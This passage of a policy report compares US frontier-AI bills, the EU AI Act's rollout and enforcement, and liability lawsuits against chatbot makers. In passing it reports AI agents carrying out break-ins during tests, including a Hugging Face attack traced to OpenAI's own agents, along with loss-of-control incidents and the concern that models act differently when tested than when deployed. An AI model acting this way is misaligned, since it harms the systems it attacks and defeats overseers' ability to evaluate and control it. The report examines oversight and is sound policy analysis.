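The licence gives the government power over the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. As in Hadfield's regulatory markets, the threat of revocation works only if officials can recognise a bad assessment before a disaster makes it obvious.

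There may also be too few IVOs. The duty to retain one would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with spare capacity, so a shortage of qualified applicants would delay that duty. Even METR is small, and the free computing it has accepted from developers might complicate its claim to independence. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on how many IVOs exist and what threatens their independence.

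The FRONTIER Act is narrow in the firms it covers but broader in the institutions it would build or use, which include a new federal office, private verifiers, and state attorneys general who ask to receive reports and can then sue. Few other proposals combine such narrow coverage with such a broad set of institutions.

### What an audit can establish

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a Washington panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and against which standard. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Schruers represents companies that would rather not face 50 sets of rules, but he is right that "audit" can mean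 very different things.

Yearly compliance audits check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough. They would have done little to prevent the rule changes of early 2026. If such audits had already applied to Anthropic, the company could probably have dropped its pledge to pause and still passed its next audit, because the auditor would have compared its conduct with the new policy. The FRONTIER Act would only have added a requirement to publish a justification for the change within 30 days.

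Audits also differ in how much confidence they deserve. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to rate this. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

A yearly compliance audit provides a level of assurance near the lower end of the scale. The auditor can establish that staff ran a required test, who signed off on the result and whether the release came afterwards. It is much harder to establish that nobody left out an embarrassing result, or that the model behaved the same way in the test as it does in use. An IVO with continuing access would provide more assurance, but it would still depend on the developer's systems for most of its evidence. If the law specified an assurance level, readers of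 a clean audit report would know how thoroughly the auditor had checked.

### Whether any law requires adequate safeguards

None of the three state laws sets a level of safety that a developer's safeguards must reach. A company that published a weak framework and followed it could comply with all of them. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and a court could have found that a developer had failed to do so.

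The FRONTIER Act would at least require an IVO to judge whether safeguards were good enough to keep a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient, because a model could pass despite posing an enormous risk if its expected benefits were large enough, and developers tend to expect enormous benefits.

Under the section on IVOs, a developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the government about its response. The section lists no penalty for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. Under the licensing rules, an IVO can keep its licence if it recommended the right remedy and the developer failed to carry it out.

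Two other parts of the bill could make up for some of this. The Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and strict regulations might create a duty that Congress had not written into the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk, which does not clearly require the catastrophe itself to be close. A bold Secretary could therefore read the phrase broadly and treat bad safeguards as an emergency, though a more cautious one might never use the power.

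No American statute on frontier AI yet requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would only partly change that. Developers do have duties under other law, however. Courts can hold a developer negligent after someone has been hurt, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks.

### Internal use and the employees who see it

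The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on a model only when it made the model available to outsiders. The Act would not have required a report on the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from deploying models internally. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety frameworks to address these risks, so from 2028 an auditor there should be able to check whether a developer followed its own rules on internal deployment. The FRONTIER Act would go further by extending an IVO's whole assessment to internal deployment.

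Timing is the main weakness, since none of these laws requires an outsider to examine a model before internal use begins. Officials learn from a summary what the company concluded about its own risks, perhaps months after staff began using the model. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues assume, a company could start using a model internally and replace it between two half-yearly IVO reports.

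Incident reports are faster but depend on what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. This probably explains why Newsom's order singled out loss of control. The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control of a frontier model. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it had good reason to believe one had occurred. OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, so even this 72-hour period would have started late.

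Employees may notice problems before outsiders do. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who might notice a problem. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections in SB 315. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. A failed Utah bill, HB 286, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

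In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the federal bill, called the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The version they introduced seven weeks later has no whistleblower section. An employee, like any member of the public, could confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would protect that employee from dismissal. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public.

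California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive the federal bill, since its limits on state law concern developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports rather than their treatment of staff. Neither the bill nor these state protections clearly settles what employees may tell an outside evaluator, a problem Balesni and Korbak raised at OpenAI. An IVO's right to speak to personnel would help, because a company could not lawfully refuse a reasonable request.

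### Vetting without a published standard

The executive branch began restricting models before Congress had agreed on any rules. Mythos prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

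Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a blog post by a former White House staffer, argues that a licensing system had emerged in practice. The government had cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI appeared to be restricting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The post claims that nobody, including the officials who granted approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it, and that without a standard, refusing was always the safest choice for an official.

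The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, but an author with ties to a developer has an interest in quick releases. Some of its predictions look too pessimistic now, because officials lifted the restrictions on Anthropic within weeks. Its account of government capacity is harder to dismiss. The administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI and fired him within days. The agency's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos, and could not even talk to other agencies.

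The author also makes a commercial argument. Developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. Each week of delay is expensive, so they have good reason to do what officials ask without testing whether the officials have the power to demand it. Informal vetting can therefore change what companies do, even though outsiders cannot tell which dangers it catches. But developers cannot prepare for it as they could for a published test, because they do not know in advance what officials will ask for.

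The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this with a formal procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order to stop or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it with fresh findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

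This would be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could ask a court to block other attempts. Officials might still invoke export controls on other grounds, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, so the bill would not necessarily have prevented the June order against Anthropic, but it would have forced officials to be more careful about their reasons.

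### State laws under federal pressure

The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump instead issued an executive order in December 2025 that created the Justice Department task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

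A president cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued, but legal and political pressure can change state legislation without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker version before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the proposal back.

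Congress can override state law, and provisions to do so have been the most disputed part of the federal proposals. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the freeze would make it do more harm than good. The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

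That clause has no expiry date, however, and covers most of what the states have done for frontier safety. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers statutes that states have already passed. If it does, states might have to stop enforcing their rules before the federal ones began, because the bill sets no later start date for the limit on state law but would give developers a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first compliance auditor.

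Trahan changed course after the November elections, releasing an outline on 19 November that would make the federal law a floor and let states keep more protective rules. She has not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirements would bring outside checks to some of the riskiest internal uses of AI.

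A floor fits the case for building institutions in several places, because Illinois could keep its audits and California could strengthen its own law. It would also lead to disputes over which rules are more protective. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so the July bill's 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter and would replace it. It would be harder to judge a state audit that is stricter about independence but gives the auditor less access. Companies would also still have to follow several laws. CCIA wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

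The bill's passage is also uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She will have to reintroduce the bill in January because bills expire at the end of each Congress. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but without Republican support the bill would fall short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

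At the December panel, Butler and Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, Illinois's audit requirement could take effect in January 2028 without a federal standard, and auditors would have to work from whatever each developer had written.

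## The European Union's AI Act

Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI in December 2026, but the European Union has had one, the AI Act, since 2024. The Act places duties on companies that make, import, distribute or use AI systems, sets conditions for the bodies that assess those systems, and requires all 27 member states to appoint authorities to enforce it. The chapter that applies only to providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The Act therefore offers an unusual chance to compare rules for developers alone with broader ones in the same law.

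### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include software for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices.

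A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, will have to manage the product's risks, run a quality management system, protect the software against attack and keep monitoring it after the sale. Employers who use the software, importers and distributors will have duties too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that rules on uses cover many ordinary businesses applies here. The Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones these duties but keeps most of them. People who suffer harm can seek compensation under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive.

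The chapter on general-purpose models covers far fewer companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider of such a model must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

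Stricter duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers must test these models, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from these duties.

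### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, explains how to do all this in more detail than the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign and argued that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

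*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes what a signatory must do about systemic risk: write a safety and security framework, prepare a detailed report on each model it puts on the market, and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. The signatory must also reassess a model whose capabilities have changed materially, but it decides which changes are material. Much of this resembles developers' own safety frameworks, so the largest companies did not have to start from nothing.

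It is less clear whether providers must let outsiders test their models. CSIS states that the Act's text does not require third-party evaluations. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that the Act requires providers of very capable models to use external experts. She may have been referring to the Code, or she may read the general duty to evaluate models as including outside testing. A developer that disagreed could take the question to court.

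According to the official text of the Omnibus, the Code and others like it have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law, although a provider can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate.

### Authorities, assessors and standards

The high-risk duties depend on a longer chain of institutions. Marcelin explains that each member state has to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority designates the organisations, called notified bodies, that assess systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the companies whose systems it assesses.

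The law is broad, but among stand-alone uses, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A company selling recruitment software would assess its own product.

Technical standards spell out what the general duties mean in engineering practice. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted for the purpose, the law presumes that it complies. Without such a standard, a company that makes recruitment software, for example, has to work out for itself what counts as adequate risk management, and the authorities may disagree.

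The chapter on general-purpose models needs much less of this. Only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces it. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can help national authorities. The Commission appointed them for two-year terms in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

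These numbers are respectable compared with METR's but small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have only about half that number. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains that staff must be EU citizens and that there is pressure to balance nationalities. Both constraints shrink an already small pool of European technical experts. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts but sets no number.

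### What started and what slipped

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By June 2026, nine of the 27 states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had made some progress and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Progress since then has been slow. In November, sixteen states had still not finished, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Ten had made only provisional decisions, and the other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had not chosen an authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to begin formal proceedings against the late states.

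The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports. The organisations writing the technical standards fell behind too.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. The table gives the resulting timetable.

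| Part of the Act | Who has duties | Who enforces | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Companies that provide or use AI systems | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | Enforcement since August 2026; new ban on non-consensual sexual images since December 2026 |
| Transparency for chatbots and AI-generated content | Companies that provide or use AI systems | As above | August 2026; December 2026 for machine-readable marks from generators already on sale |
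| Stand-alone high-risk uses | Providers, users, importers, distributors | Mainly national authorities | December 2027, moved from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside products | As above | Mainly national authorities | August 2028, moved from August 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Providers of the models | AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

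The official reasons for the delay mostly concern institutions. The Omnibus states that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in companies' costs. The European Commission had given much the same reasons when it proposed the change in November 2025, after consulting businesses and others. According to Lawfare, its proposal would have linked the new start date to when standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. Legislators set a fixed date instead. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies cannot easily interpret and postponing those duties a second time.

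The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A company that launches its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor launching a month later would face, provided it does not significantly change the design. The exemption is less useful for AI products that need frequent redesign, but the postponement still gave companies sixteen more months to put exempt systems on sale.

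The Omnibus includes a stopgap for the shortage of assessors. For 18 months from July 2026, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so the bodies need to obtain a designation under the AI Act in the meantime.

### The Commission's first requests

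The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a violation. McNeil adds that the Commission can interview staff during investigations and cut a company off from the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

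The Office used its powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

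In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about the summer's break-ins, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

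Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, notes that legal experts disagree about how far the Act applies to those incidents. The break-ins happened during tests, and the Code calls for a detailed report only once a model goes on the market. Officials therefore know least about models in internal use, as they do under American law.

By early December the Commission had apparently neither fined any provider of general-purpose models nor opened a formal investigation into one. Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations could follow. On 2 December, when the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps, according to The Brussels Times'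 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Violating the ban itself can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Easier to enforce or easier to write

Advocates of narrow reform can point out that the general-purpose chapter needed only one Commission office and one code to be ready on time, while the high-risk duties needed standards, guidelines, assessors and 27 governments. If each government had a 90% chance of appointing its authorities on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 27 would do so would be about 6% (0.9^27), and the actual on-time rate was much lower than 90%.

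Legislators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, would go further and have a central EU authority oversee AI. Her government is late in setting up its own oversight, which gives her a reason to prefer a central authority. She blames part of the delay on the EU's decision to amend the law in the meantime.

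The opposing argument is that the general-purpose duties started on time because they left so much to the companies. Providers assess their own risks, often with methods they already use, and the Code they follow is voluntary. Standards for high-risk systems are harder to write because they have to define good practice in hiring, lending and medicine.

Broad coverage alone does not explain why the high-risk duties were delayed. The transparency rules cover a huge number of businesses, yet most of these rules started on schedule, with four extra months for some existing systems. The ban on non-consensual sexual images also applies across the economy, and it took effect less than five months after the Omnibus introduced it. Companies could prepare for both without a long list of technical standards or a certificate from an assessor.

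Companies may also fail to comply with a duty after it takes effect. Publishing a summary of training content is among the simplest duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission had supplied a template. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies still had not published a summary, though some of their models may have been old enough to have a 2027 deadline.

Simpler drafting explains the timetable better, since simple rules started on time whether they covered few companies or many. But central enforcement has mattered since then, because the AI Office could question more than 30 companies within weeks of getting its powers, without waiting for any national government. A small Austrian business that fails to label its chatbot breaks a rule already in force, but as of November Austria had not chosen an authority to enforce it.

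The order of the work matters for reformers who want oversight to cover more than developers. The EU set a date for the high-risk duties before the institutions they depended on existed, and had to postpone the duties when those institutions were late. It could have begun with simple duties and central enforcement, then added the more technical duties once standards and assessors were ready. But governments that were already slow to meet a legal deadline might have taken even longer without one.

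## Courts, attorneys general and insurers

The EU's AI Office can question a developer before anyone gets hurt, while a court usually becomes involved after a victim sues. Courts rarely tell developers how to build or test their models, but they can still change how developers work, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

### How liability works

Tort law lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. In the most common claim, negligence, the victim has to prove four things:

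- **Duty:** the developer owed the victim reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it failed to take that care, for example by releasing a chatbot without safeguards that a careful company would have used.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm.
- **Damages:** the victim suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

A requirement to show physical injury can defeat a claim even if the company behaved badly. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a federal court in New York that dismissed claims that a gambling company's platform had made people addicted, because state law required a physical injury. Someone who says a chatbot fed their delusions but suffered no physical harm could lose for the same reason.

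Victims can also claim that a product was defective, in which case they don't always have to prove that the company was careless. If the claim is about a faulty design, though, many American courts still ask whether a safer one was feasible.

Liability lets the developer choose its precautions, such as testing more, adding safeguards or cancelling a release. But the developer may learn what counted as reasonable care only when a court rules, perhaps years later. Statutes can make the standard clearer. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a breach of duty. According to a motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of eight lawsuits against OpenAI rely on this doctrine. A new legal duty can therefore matter in court even if the responsible agency never enforces it, unless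 the statute rules out such use.

### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

Shavell's first consideration is who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than officials, liability works better than regulation because it lets companies choose the precautions. This favours liability for frontier AI, since developers hold most of the evidence about their models. A lawsuit also lets victims demand internal documents and question staff under oath, powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. But developers know less about new dangers than about familiar ones, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

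How well liability deters a developer also depends on whether the company could pay for the harm. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard costing $400 million that removed the risk would leave society $600 million better off on average, but the developer $300 million worse off.

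| Developer (invented numbers) | Most it could pay | Its expected cost from a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $1 billion in assets | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Large developer with $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| The same large developer with $200 billion of insurance at a fair price | $300 billion | $300 million |
| Developer that could pay for everything | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

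The start-up has the least reason to be careful, although its model could do just as much damage. Even the insured developer would reject the $400 million safeguard.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial solution in which courts would add punitive damages to ordinary compensation when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe it could never pay for. The large uninsured developer in the example leaves $900 million of expected loss to other people. If the same carelessness also had a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $18 billion for that accident would restore the missing incentive (5% of $18 billion is $900 million). However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation.

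Shavell's third consideration is the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, may be unable to prove it, or may each have lost too little to justify suing. If only one in ten victims sues successfully, the developer pays for about a tenth of the harm. A person who dies after months of conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record, but a company that loses data to a hacker may never find out which model the hacker used.

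The fourth is administrative cost. Regulators have to pay inspectors even in years without an accident, while courts spend money only when someone sues. Relying on courts saves little when there are only five to ten frontier developers to inspect, and lawsuits can become expensive quickly. Field (2026) reports in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* that survivors of one shooting filed 30 suits against OpenAI in a single wave.

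Together, the tests support using liability for harm to individual chatbot users, where the victim is known and the company can usually pay, and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell recommended using both, and warned that companies would do no more than regulations required if compliance protected them from lawsuits.

### Two lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

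In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about the app's design and lack of warnings to proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while the defence lawyers on Mondaq say it left that question open. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled before trial. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the January 2026 agreement came alongside settlements in four other cases. The terms were not public, so other developers could not tell how much the alleged failures had cost.

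Character.AI had already made its main change in autumn 2025, when it announced that users under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. This withdrew the company's core service from a whole group of customers, a bigger change than adding a warning label. Garcia's suit was one of several pressures on the company, so it was probably not the only cause.

The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). Lawsuits alone did not ruin it, since it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because of computing and staff costs. The company hoped to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims against it, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

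CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that on 2 December Character.AI announced it would sell its app and business to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, and sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. The combined $44.7 million is below the low end of Character.AI's own estimate of its liabilities, $50 million to $100 million. The company may have other assets, but people with unresolved claims have reason to worry about Shavell's second test, whether a defendant can pay for the full harm it causes.

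State attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data, including children's chat records, in the company's Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. On 3 December, the objecting attorneys general asked for a seven-day delay to the sale hearing due the following week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

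Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide, and the case, Raine v. OpenAI, is ongoing. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. The company says that its terms prohibit asking for advice on self-harm, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the product. The family's lawyer replies that Raine used the chatbot as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

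MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI. Raine is one of them. The latest known step came in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was then at an early stage, a year after the Raines sued.

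OpenAI changed ChatGPT much sooner. It introduced parental controls and stopped the chatbot from discussing suicide with users under 18, though Thubron notes that it relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month later. No court had ordered the changes, so OpenAI was free to revise them. The known changes at both companies concern what young users can do with a chatbot and do not give anyone inside either company new power to stop a release.

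### Liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, which settles in Europe the question that Garcia's case left in dispute. National laws based on it apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone hurt by a defective AI system does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.

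The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company can try to rebut that presumption. These rules reduce the advantage developers get from holding most of the records. However, the directive covers only certain losses to individuals. If an AI agent damaged a business's systems, the business would need another legal route.

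A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier too. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still mostly governs claims that depend on a developer's fault, and the rules on proof differ by country.

### What attorneys general can demand

Attorneys general can sue on behalf of all of a state's consumers, which helps when individual victims lack money or evidence. Florida's sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight others filed coordinated suits on 14 October, and California's followed in November. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The suits cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and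 OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa makes a separate claim about how autonomous agents were tested, so consumer law may extend to what a developer does before release.

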